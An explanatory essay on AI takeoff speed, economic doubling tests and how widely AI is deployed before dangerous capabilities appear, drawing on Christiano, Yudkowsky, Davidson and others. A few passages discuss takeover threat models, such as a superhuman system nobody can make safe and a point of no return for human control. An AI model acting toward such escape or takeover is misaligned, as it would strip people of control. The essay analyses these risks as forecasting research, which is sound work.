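# Takeoff speed and how much AI is deployed before dangerous capabilities appear

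## What takeoff speed and deployment mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how long it will last, and much of the disagreement is about what the world will look like shortly before the most powerful systems arrive. In particular, they disagree about whether weaker AI will already run much of the economy when the first AI able to cause a catastrophe exists, or whether most firms will hardly have used it.

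In a slow takeoff, banks and hospitals have used AI for years before dangerous capabilities appear, their staff have seen it go wrong in ordinary ways, and the economy is growing visibly faster than it used to. In a fast takeoff, the latest economic figures still look normal when those capabilities appear. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), expects something close to the slow case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects economic output to stay roughly on trend until dangerous capabilities appear.

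Writers use "takeoff speed" for two different quantities, how fast AI capability grows and how much AI people have deployed. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett collected the definitions in use because when he pressed people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff, he often found that they meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

### Output, deployment and danger

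World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. A convenient measure of its growth is the doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. At a steady yearly growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 3% growth, roughly the recent rate, output doubles in a little over 23 years. At 5% it doubles in about 14 years, and at 20% in a bit under four. Tom Davidson, in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), treats 5% as a sign that something very unusual is going on and 20% as a pace at which people would struggle to keep up. Christiano's 2018 test of takeoff speed also uses doublings, and is based on whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

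Deployment means using an AI system for real work. It is public if outsiders can use the system and internal if only its developer does. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because a survey of ordinary firms will miss it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself" (quoted in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). If the description is right, the model did real work inside the company before any customer had it.

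The same report, from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, from when it reaches widely used products and when it first has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The deployment lag is the delay between a capability existing and people using it widely. Language models drafted most of the report and its human authors checked it, so it is more useful for its distinctions than as independent evidence.

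Estimates of that lag vary widely. In American manufacturing, Sarma and colleagues note, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a person becomes a ChatGPT user by typing one question, while a whole manufacturing sector becomes more productive only once a large part of it has benefited from the new machines. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, proposes a more demanding measure called the diffusion gap, which is the time from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. These are one writer's odds, and the period he measures starts with a system so capable that it may already be dangerous.

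How much AI people will have deployed before dangerous capabilities appear depends on how long adoption takes relative to the deployment window, which is the time between the first AI useful enough for wide adoption and the first AI dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If the window lasts ten years and most firms need four to adopt a new tool, AI will be in use nearly everywhere when the danger arrives. If the window lasts only eighteen months, most of those firms will still be running trials.

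The window closes when a dangerous capability appears, meaning an ability that could cause or enable a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system well short of human ability overall might still pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written policies that tie extra precautions to particular abilities. Each developer sets its own thresholds. A company may announce that a model has crossed one when the model could not cause a catastrophe, or may miss a model that could.

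The point of no return is the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo describes a case in which this point has passed before any visible disaster. A superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he adds that people would probably lose influence over a period rather than on a single day.

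### Bostrom's categories

The classic definitions of "slow" and "fast" takeoff come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They are based on the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

Behind the categories is a simple equation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

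Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast; if both double, the rate does not change. A takeoff can therefore speed up sharply when AI systems start to do the research themselves, provided that recalcitrance does not rise as fast as optimization power.

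Bostrom cared about the length of the transition because it limits what people can do in the meantime. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a discussion of his terms from a 2019 summer programme, he argued that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem.

The equation leaves out customers, factories and output, however, and Bostrom measures takeoff only from human-level AI, when much deployment may already have happened. If human-level AI became superintelligent within two days, his scheme would class the takeoff as fast whether weaker AI had already remade half of all industries or no firm had ever used AI. Davidson starts measuring earlier for a related reason. In the summary of his report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in June 2023, he explains that he thinks the bigger dispute is about the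 period before human level, when AI is still weaker than people but already hugely useful.

### Date, speed and continuity

People debating takeoff often conflate the date when powerful AI arrives, the speed of growth around that date, and whether growth is continuous or jumps.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, separates the date when AI reaches a given capability from the speed of progress afterwards, because people who agree on the date can still disagree about the speed. She supposes that in 2028 AI can automate all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring. On the view she calls fast, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have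 taken people centuries follow within months, weeks or even days. On the view she calls slow, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical side of AI production, so the change takes years, which Bostrom would call "moderate". Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect research to speed up only modestly, or not at all.

Takeoff speed and arrival date are still related, but the direction depends on what one holds fixed. Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he defines as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can), a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because the weaker systems along the way did less to speed up research. But nobody knows how difficult AGI is. If it is easy, it should come sooner, and Davidson's model also gives a faster takeoff. Cotra likewise expects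 slower takeoffs to go with later dates. So one can infer little about takeoff speed from a forecast that AGI is five years away without knowing the forecaster's reasons.

Continuity is separate from speed. Growth is continuous if each system is only a little better than the best one before it, and discontinuous if one system is far better than all earlier ones. A laboratory might go from AI less capable than an office clerk to AI beyond any human expert in six months through a hundred small steps, which would be continuous and extremely fast. Or a single invention might produce a large leap, followed by twenty years of very little progress.

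Whether takeoff looks sudden can also depend on what is measured. In Cotra's fast scenario, physical technology hardly improves at first and then improves very quickly, while the cognitive abilities of AI systems grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. People outside the AI companies would experience the change as sudden, though engineers inside them might see fast, continuous progress.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

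Capability takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems become able to do more, whether or not anyone uses them. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows, which also depends on adoption and on developers' decisions about release.

AI capability and its effect on jobs can change at different speeds, as an example from bookkeeping shows. If a company released a program that could do a small shop's accounts without a mistake, capability would rise on the day of release. But a shopkeeper who trusts her bookkeeper, and whose tax office wants a human signature, might not switch for two years, and her neighbours might take anything from one year to ten. If the programs had instead improved a little every year for a decade while the law required a human signature, and parliament then dropped the requirement, bookkeepers would feel the effect within months even though capability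 had grown slowly.

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, impact takeoff could be slow even after a fast capability takeoff, if regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles hold back very capable AI and ease gradually over decades. Impact could also grow faster than capability, if delays in adoption shrink as AI gets better. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, and also harder to forecast because more things influence it.

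AI's economic impact can lag and then surge even without legal barriers. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose the AI-driven part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and doubles every year, while the rest doesn't grow. AI then adds 0.1% to total output in the first year and about 1.6% in the fifth, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year. In the tenth year it adds about 34%, even though the AI-driven part's growth rate has not changed.

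Capability takeoff and impact takeoff can happen at different times or speeds, so they need different measures. Davidson measures impact by growth in output, for instance by how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. For capability, he mainly counts the years from when AI could "readily" automate a fifth of all cognitive work to when it could automate all of it, weighting each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. They need not have started, so AI could be able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work while doing almost none of it. Davidson concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure this capability at present, whereas statisticians already publish figures for output.

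The distinction also resolves some apparent disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting a capability and the second its consequences.

### Why earlier deployment matters

Wide use of weaker AI would produce warnings. Davidson and Kokotajlo both list "warning shots" first among their reasons to care about takeoff speed. They mean clear evidence of danger while there is still time to act, such as smaller failures that people can learn from. Using these weaker systems also gives engineers practice at finding and fixing faults. Davidson expects alignment work to be especially valuable on systems that resemble the later dangerous ones but don't yet pose the same risk.

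People defending against a dangerous system might also be better placed. A society that has grown richer with AI's help can spend more on protection, and it may have AI tools that find security holes before attackers do. This benefit is less certain than the others. Davidson mentions that earlier systems could dramatically change the balance between attack and defence in computer security, but either side could gain.

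Several of these benefits come partly from having more time and partly from using AI more widely, and the two are easy to confuse. A developer that kept a moderately capable system to itself for five years would have that time for alignment research, but the rest of the world would get few of the warnings and none of the tools that wider use would provide.

Deployment also has drawbacks, including dependence. In another of Kokotajlo's cases, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy while their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. Deployment then helps bring on the point of no return, because so many people are making money from the systems that political opposition blocks efforts to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power.

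Wider use of AI also creates more ways for it to cause harm. Kokotajlo worries that persuasion tools could wreck a society's ability to reason about its problems while AI is still not very capable at anything else. He also considers the spread of tools that would let a group cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. A hospital that can no longer schedule operations or check prescriptions without AI is in trouble if the system fails, whether or not the failure is deliberate.

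## The four-year and one-year doubling test

In his blog post *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined "slow takeoff" in a way that could be tested with economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". It is fast if output doubles within a year without such a four-year doubling first. Christiano expected slow takeoff, mainly because he thought somewhat weaker AI would come earlier and already be very useful.

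He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling, and added "etc.", which suggests a general rule that output will not double in n years unless it has already doubled in 4n years.

An economy that doubles in T years grows by an average of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which is 9.1% for a doubling in eight years, 18.9% for four, 41.4% for two and 100% for one. So in a "slow" takeoff, the world economy grows for four years at roughly six times its recent rate of about 3%.

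World output has never, on record, grown nearly as fast as a slow takeoff would require. In another post, *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, and the shortest took 15 years, an average of 4.7% a year. The forecasting firm IHS Markit projected growth of 6.0% for 2021, which it said would be the strongest year since 1973. A slow takeoff would require more than three times the projected rate for four years in a row.

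The word "slow" has annoyed people for this reason, including Raemon, who wrote *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Suppose that in two worlds output first doubles within a single year starting in January 2040. In the slow world, output may already have doubled between 2036 and 2040. In the fast world, it may have grown by 3% a year, or about 13% in total. The slow world therefore changes faster during those four years. A reviewer of Raemon's post took "fast" to mean a steep curve, which is reasonable but doesn't match Christiano's usage, in which "slow" means that the economy speeds up in stages.

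### What "before" has to mean

Christiano's wording does not specify whether the four-year interval may overlap the one-year interval. If it may, and only has to finish first, almost any takeoff passes the test. Unless the economy shrank in the three years between, output was lower four years ago than one year ago, so it will reach double its level of four years ago before it reaches double its level of one year ago. A four-year doubling therefore finishes before the first one-year doubling, however sudden the jump.

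For example, suppose the world economy grows at 3% a year until one New Year's Day and then doubles in twelve months. It completes a four-year doubling in mid-November, about seven weeks before it completes the one-year doubling. On the overlapping reading this counts as a slow takeoff, although growth was normal until the final year.

Kokotajlo reads the criterion more strictly, requiring the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling starts. He applies the same rule in a study of past growth for the research group AI Impacts. Under this reading, the economy in the example fails the test, because it grew by only 13% in the four years before the jump. Only the strict reading lets the test separate the futures that Christiano and his opponents have in mind, and all the calculations below use it.

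Even on the strict reading, the main test and its companion can disagree. If output grew at 3% a year, then at 18.9% a year for exactly four years, and then doubled in one year, it would pass the main test but fail the companion, because it would have grown by only 86% in the eight years before its first two-year doubling began. Ten years of growth at 9.1% a year, followed directly by a one-year doubling, would pass the companion and fail the main test.

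The ambiguity also makes it hard to know what forecasters have been predicting. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, repeats Christiano's wording in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018). By April 2025, 221 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 57%. Metaculus' version of the companion, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61% in September 2025, with 45 forecasters. Taken literally, "complete before" allows an overlap, so anyone who expects a two-year doubling at some point should have answered close to 100%. Presumably most forecasters had the strict reading in mind or weren't thinking about overlaps.

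The 57% is also puzzling because forecasters at Metaculus, answering a separate question, gave only a 43% chance that world output will double over any four-year interval before 2050. A four-year doubling that comes before a one-year doubling can't be more likely than a four-year doubling, at least by the same deadline. Different people answered the two questions, so they may disagree. But it seems more likely that those who answered 57% were setting aside futures in which neither doubling happens. If so, their answer is about the order of the two doublings, and most of them could still doubt that either will come by 2050.

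### Why threefold growth is the dividing line

How quickly would AI have to grow for takeoff to be fast by this test? Christiano worked through a simple case in the discussion below *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is just what people produce plus what AI produces. (His comment calls this "perfect complements" at one point, but the sums are for substitutes.)

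Let human output stay at 1, let AI output be x, and let AI output multiply by g every year. Total output is 1 + x now and 1 + gx a year from now. It exactly doubles over the year if

1 + gx = 2(1 + x), which gives x = 1 / (g − 2).

The first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches this level. If g is 2 or less, there is no such level, because AI output at most doubles in a year and human output doesn't grow, so their total less than doubles. Someone in the same discussion missed this and restated the example with AI's value doubling each year and world output going from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. With AI growing at that rate, world output would never double within a year.

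With Christiano's own figure of g = 3, the one-year doubling starts at x = 1, when AI produces as much as people do, and total output goes from 2 to 4 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. Output therefore grew by a factor of 1.98 in the four years before the one-year doubling, just short of a doubling. If human output also grows by 3% a year, as it roughly does now, the factor is about 2.2 and takeoff is slow.

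With g = 10, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. AI output was about 1% of human output one year before the doubling started, and practically nothing four years before. Total output grew by 12.5% over those four years, or by 26% if human output grows too, so this is a fast takeoff by a wide margin.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Growth of total output over the previous four years, human output constant | The same, human output growing 3% a year | Takeoff |
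|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | ×2.85 | ×3.13 | slow |
| 3 | 1 | ×1.98 | ×2.19 | slow |
| 4 | 0.5 | ×1.50 | ×1.67 | fast |
| 5 | 0.33 | ×1.33 | ×1.49 | fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | ×1.12 | ×1.26 | fast |

*The second column assumes constant human output; if human output grows by 3% a year, the one-year doubling starts at a slightly lower level of AI output.*

The line falls near 3 because, at any of the faster rates, AI output is negligible four years before the one-year doubling. Total output is then about 1, so AI must add about 1, matching human output, for the total to double before the one-year doubling starts. By the formula, when g = 3, the one-year doubling starts exactly when AI output equals human output. If AI grows faster, it can double the world economy within a year while its output is still smaller than human output, and the four-year doubling never happens. If human output grows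 at 3%, the line moves up to about 3.2.

The test can classify nearly identical economies differently. If AI output multiplies by 3.1 each year, again with 3% human growth, total output multiplies by 2.10 over the four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI output multiplies by 3.4 each year, total output multiplies by 1.89, so takeoff is fast. In both cases, people would have lived through several years of extraordinary growth.

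When Christiano first proposed the test, he gave fast takeoff a 30% chance, and in the later discussion he raised this to 40–50%. This was a smaller move towards Yudkowsky than it sounds, because he said that almost all of the probability was on worlds close to the test's dividing line. He gave less than 10% to very sudden scenarios, in which AI goes from little effect to overwhelming effect with hardly anything in between. "Fast by the doubling test" therefore covers both worlds where output had already grown to 1.9 times its earlier level and worlds where nobody had noticed a change, and people usually worry about the second kind.

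### What the simple sum leaves out

When Christiano made these comments, he thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year. That rate alone would imply a fast takeoff, but he expected other factors to slow it. AI research needs computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers, and capital grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour, so doubling the labour won't double the research. Part of AI's growth also came from rapid increases in investment, which become hard to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

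Takeoff could be faster because most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a tiny minority of people do. Christiano reasoned that if half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it was doing the work of billions. The growth rate g would then rise instead of staying fixed, and AI could go from well below human output to well above it in less time than the table implies.

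However, the assumption that matters most is probably perfect substitution between AI and people. People and AI are complements when each makes the other more productive, so they produce more together than they would separately. Christiano thinks the complementarity is obviously massive at present, and that even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly.

To see why, suppose total output is 1 + x + 2√x instead of 1 + x. The extra term is the gain from humans and AI working together. This gain is large, since total output is 4 instead of 2 when AI output equals human output. If AI output grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling now starts when x is about 0.25 and total output is 2.26. Total output four years earlier was 1.04, so it has grown by a factor of 2.17 and takeoff is slow. When AI and human work were perfect substitutes, the same fivefold growth gave a factor of 1.33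 and a fast takeoff.

The difference comes from the early years. When AI output is 1% of human output, it adds 1% to the total under substitution. Under this formula it adds 21%, which is the same 1% plus 20% from working together (2√0.01 = 0.2). AI therefore has a noticeable effect on world output much sooner, and the growth spreads over more years. The dividing line for growth in AI output moves from a factor of about 3 a year to about 5.6, or to about 4.3 if the gain from working together is half as large.

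Complementarity doesn't always slow takeoff, though. In the extreme case, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of human work. A delivery firm with route-planning software still needs one driver per van, and once every driver has the best possible route, more software adds nothing. In an economy like this, output would grow no faster than human work allows, however much AI there was. If AI then learned to drive too, the firm could run as many vans as it could buy, and output might double within a year after decades of ordinary growth. Complementarity produces a slow takeoff only if AI raises output a lot while it still depends on people.

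Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strong the effect will be. One believed that complementarity is low enough to ignore, and cited Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts become the bottleneck. If AI does nine-tenths of a job a thousand times faster, the person doing the last tenth still limits the whole, so most of the gain comes from removing the person. Christiano grants that full automation may have big advantages of this sort. But he puts perhaps a 30% chance on one form of complementarity, in which AI systems are good at short tasks while people remain better at long ones, being enough by itself for an unambiguously slow takeoff. Neither had measurements to settle the matter.

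### Which prices to use

The calculations so far treat output as a single quantity, but statisticians have to add up different things, such as bread, haircuts and software, weighting them by price. If AI changes prices drastically, whether output has doubled can depend on which prices they use.

Wentworth gives an example in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* An economy produces 3 units of apples and 3 units of brass, each selling for $1 a unit. Then someone discovers a much better way to make brass, so its price falls to ten cents and people buy 15 units, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. If this all happened in one year, whether it counted as a one-year doubling would depend on which prices were used.

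The US Bureau of Economic Analysis avoids choosing between the two by chaining, which means calculating growth between neighbouring years and multiplying the results together. For each pair of years, it takes the geometric mean of growth at old prices and growth at new prices. For apples and brass, that is √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02, just over a doubling. Wentworth notes that many other agencies still use the prices of a fixed recent year. Christiano's criterion doesn't specify a method, so two competent statisticians could disagree about whether the same history meets it.

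The larger worry is that goods whose price collapses nearly vanish from output figures. Wentworth estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of about a trillion since 1960, yet official US output has grown only about sixfold. He concludes that even after an enormous jump in AI, output measured at post-jump prices might look smooth, because the things AI had not made cheaper would dominate the total.

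An extreme case shows how much progress in AI might not appear in measured output. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy ten times cheaper, the other half keeps its price, and people go on buying the two halves in the same proportions. The same money now buys 1.82 times as much. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper instead, the money would buy just under 2.00 times as much. The technology is a thousand times better in the second case, but measured output is only 10% higher and has not quite doubled in either case.

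There are good replies to this objection, at least for a test that covers only a few years. Over sixty years, an invention can go from priceless to almost free, but a chained index captures much of the growth while the product is still expensive. Wentworth accepts that, with chaining, dramatic growth in one sector raises measured output for a few years, until prices fall far enough to shrink the sector's weight.

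Measured growth also depends heavily on how people respond to the lower price. In the brass example, total spending on brass fell from $3 to $1.50, so brass came to matter less. If people had bought 60 units at the new price, they would have spent $6 on brass, and output would have multiplied by 2.7 at new prices and 10.5 at old ones, more than doubling by either measure. If firms buy so much more AI as its price falls that their total spending on it rises, AI will become a larger part of measured output.

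Over short periods, output growth is roughly the average of each product's growth, weighted by its share of spending. The economist Philip Trammell, whose model the essay *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* discusses, infers that "mid-life" products drive most growth, because new products grow quickly but have a tiny share of spending, while mature ones have a large share but have stopped growing. Doubling output in four years takes growth of 18.9% a year. To produce that by itself, a group of AI products growing at 50% a year would need about 38% of all spending. Every office could use AI for years but spend so little on it that no four-year doubling took place before much more powerful AI set off a one-year doubling. The test would then class the takeoff as fast despite nearly universal deployment.

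AI research is hard to value because most of its benefit comes later. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast on some plausible measures of output and slow on others, depending on how they value AI research relative to other intellectual work. He suggests counting human intellectual work as equally valuable in every field. Another option, which he says is more charitable to his own prediction, is to use the values that alien accountants would assign if they estimated the long-run worth of everything on Earth. He considers a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that measure, but nobody publishes such figures.

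### Recoveries that look like takeoff

Output can also grow quickly because it has just collapsed. After a deep enough recession, pandemic or war, rebuilding could double output within four years, or even one, without any new technology.

In practice the collapse would have to be far worse than anything recent. For a recovery alone to count as a one-year doubling, world output would first have to fall by half. For a four-year doubling it would have to fall by about 44%, if it returned to a 3% growth trend by the end of the four years. Johnson (2021), writing in April of that year, estimated that world output fell by nearly 10% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020 and took four quarters to recover. Regaining a loss of that size takes growth of about 11%. According to Kose, Lee and Sugawara (2026), in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*, the recovery from the pandemic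 was the strongest after any global recession since 1960, and five years into it output per person was only 10% above its 2019 level.

Smaller declines can still make the test hard to apply over long stretches of history. World output fell between 1100 and 1300 and then doubled over the next three centuries, and Kokotajlo had to decide whether this counted as a sudden acceleration. Technically it did not, because an earlier doubling had finished before the decline, and he doubted that it was the kind of case that matters.

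Rewording the test to measure growth from the previous peak solves the problem, because recovering lost output then doesn't count. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130% of* (2020) compares output with its highest level in any previous year. A bet by the economist Bryan Caplan, the subject of Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will* (2024), also uses the previous peak. The doubling test would require output to reach twice its highest level in any year before the interval began.

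Calendar-year figures have their own drawback, as they blur the start of a boom. If output were flat until the end of June and then grew at a rate of 100% a year, the next year's total would be only 86% above that of the year the boom began. The first recorded one-year doubling would come a year later, and by then the figures would include eighteen months of explosive growth that could help complete a four-year doubling.

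## Why slower growth might mean more deployment

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. The slightly worse AI would be nearly as valuable, making the economy grow almost as fast and giving its owner almost as much military power. People who stand to gain that much will build it and put it to work as soon as they can. Weaker AI will therefore have already changed the world by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives.

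In 2018 he guessed that AI able to produce growth of, say, 50% a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI able to produce 100%. Most of the deployment would happen in those years. The essay *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that in a slow takeoff, AI will be a significant part of the world long before it is superhuman, unless for some reason nobody uses it for anything practical.

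The argument could fail if the slightly worse AI is worth very little, if something much better replaces it after only a month, or if the law keeps it off the market. Yudkowsky made all three points in September 2021, first in a commentary on Christiano's post and then in a long online conversation with him.

### Whether a slightly worse AI is worth nearly as much

Yudkowsky accepts that there is always a precursor, but he rejects the inference that similar technology has similar value. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An AI system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights contains 95% of the technology but may have less than 10% of the impact. He knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth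 a tenth as much, and no cryptocurrency that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth of its transactions.

He returned most often to the example of human evolution. He reckoned that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the debate, notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the planet, but the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

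The essay also estimates how much warning such a jump might give. The intermediate steps between chimpanzees and humans took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so a takeoff on that schedule would count as fast. The essay calls the comparison forced, and there is no particular reason for evolution and engineering to follow the same schedule.

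Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for useful abilities such as designing tools, doing science or passing on culture, so a simple change could make them far better at all three even though it had not happened earlier. In general, a feature that nobody is optimising can change very suddenly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units, but only because the chief executive had ignored an obvious way of making money.

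Yudkowsky thought this missed that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant takes chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our ancestors never encountered. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those same brains can learn all of it. He conceded that the path to generality should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for it. But he took humans as proof that a small design change can open up many fields at once, and he saw no reason why developers must first find a less general system that can still double the world economy.

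Christiano seems to me to have the better argument in the exchange about chimpanzees, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reaches the same conclusion. But his argument shows less than it appears to, because the profit motive explains why developers would adopt every improvement they can find, not why those improvements should be similar in size. If the most valuable ability depends on one last insight, even a highly motivated company has to wait for that insight.

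The word "slightly" is also a problem, because progress can be smooth on one measure and sudden on another. The essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about improvement on some benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Christiano responded to this kind of objection by forecasting things people do care about, such as the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it. He expected those to rise gradually too, and they are the right measures for a question about deployment. Yudkowsky did not think either measure would show when AI becomes dangerous.

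### Whether somebody builds and sells it first

Even if a slightly less capable AI would be worth a fortune, someone has to build it before the more powerful one arrives. Christiano thought investors would fund it. He argued that if a group can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would have had six months of enormous profits.

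Yudkowsky expected the first dangerous system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale at the time. He pointed out that important inventions often come from a small, unusual project in a large field. The Wright brothers spent a tiny part of what the world spent on improving transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. His modern example was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was trying to build a system like that.

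Christiano read AlphaGo differently. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem. In his view, that kind of change moves progress ahead by a few years, but it can happen only once. He expected hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars to be going into AI by the time it could automate AI research, and a field with that much money in it has few neglected problems. He would be very surprised if somebody spent $1 billion on a system and then earned $100 billion a year from it. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year.

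Yudkowsky thought this assumed that everyone would know which line of research led to powerful AI, and that many competitors would already be spending as much on it as it deserved. He thought those assumptions fit chipmaking better than most technologies, and that even in chipmaking, TSMC was ahead of the other firms. He didn't rule out such a world, but he objected to treating it as the default.

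Heavy investment probably makes a cheap, unnoticed breakthrough less likely, but it is much weaker evidence of widespread deployment. When Yudkowsky asked whether the trillions invested in AI would come from current profits or the hope of future ones, Christiano said largely hope, though he thought revenues would probably also be in the trillions. Investors can pay for enormous data centres years before most firms have found a use for the AI that runs in them. A developer with that backing can start on its next model without first selling the current one.

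### The dispute over deployment lag

Christiano argued that weak AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and AI in between will take an intermediate length of time. This was his answer to the objection that even profitable products take time to spread. If firms needed ten years to adopt any AI, they would not yet have adopted the AI developed in the ten years before powerful AI arrived.

A program that reads invoices but makes mistakes has to fit in with a firm's existing software, and somebody has to check its work. A system as capable as an experienced accountant could learn the firm's software and ask about anything it didn't understand, so the firm could start using it within weeks. If AI improves gradually from the first kind to the second, intermediate systems should reach many firms before the most capable ones exist.

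Yudkowsky objected that most of the lag comes from regulators, laws and large organisations that are slow to change, and has little to do with the technology. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would help little. Flawless machine translation would not let firms hire freely across borders, because language is only one of the barriers, and an AI that could build houses cheaply would not help where building them is illegal.

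Yudkowsky suggested, for example, that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it. Christiano thought self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use by then, so the important question was whether their owners could install the improvements. He also saw plenty of room for AI to help in other industries, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He said some governments might refuse to allow this, but it would be odd if they all did. Yudkowsky answered that governments can all make the same choice, since the whole developed world refuses open borders.

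The disagreement is partly about economic output, and AI can be widely deployed without raising output much. Yudkowsky allowed that if the world lasted until 2035, neural networks might be as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005, which most people would consider a lot of deployment. He also said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. His argument about regulation is therefore a reason to expect AI to be used in programming and office work well before it does much for housing or medicine, but a much weaker reason to expect an economy without AI.

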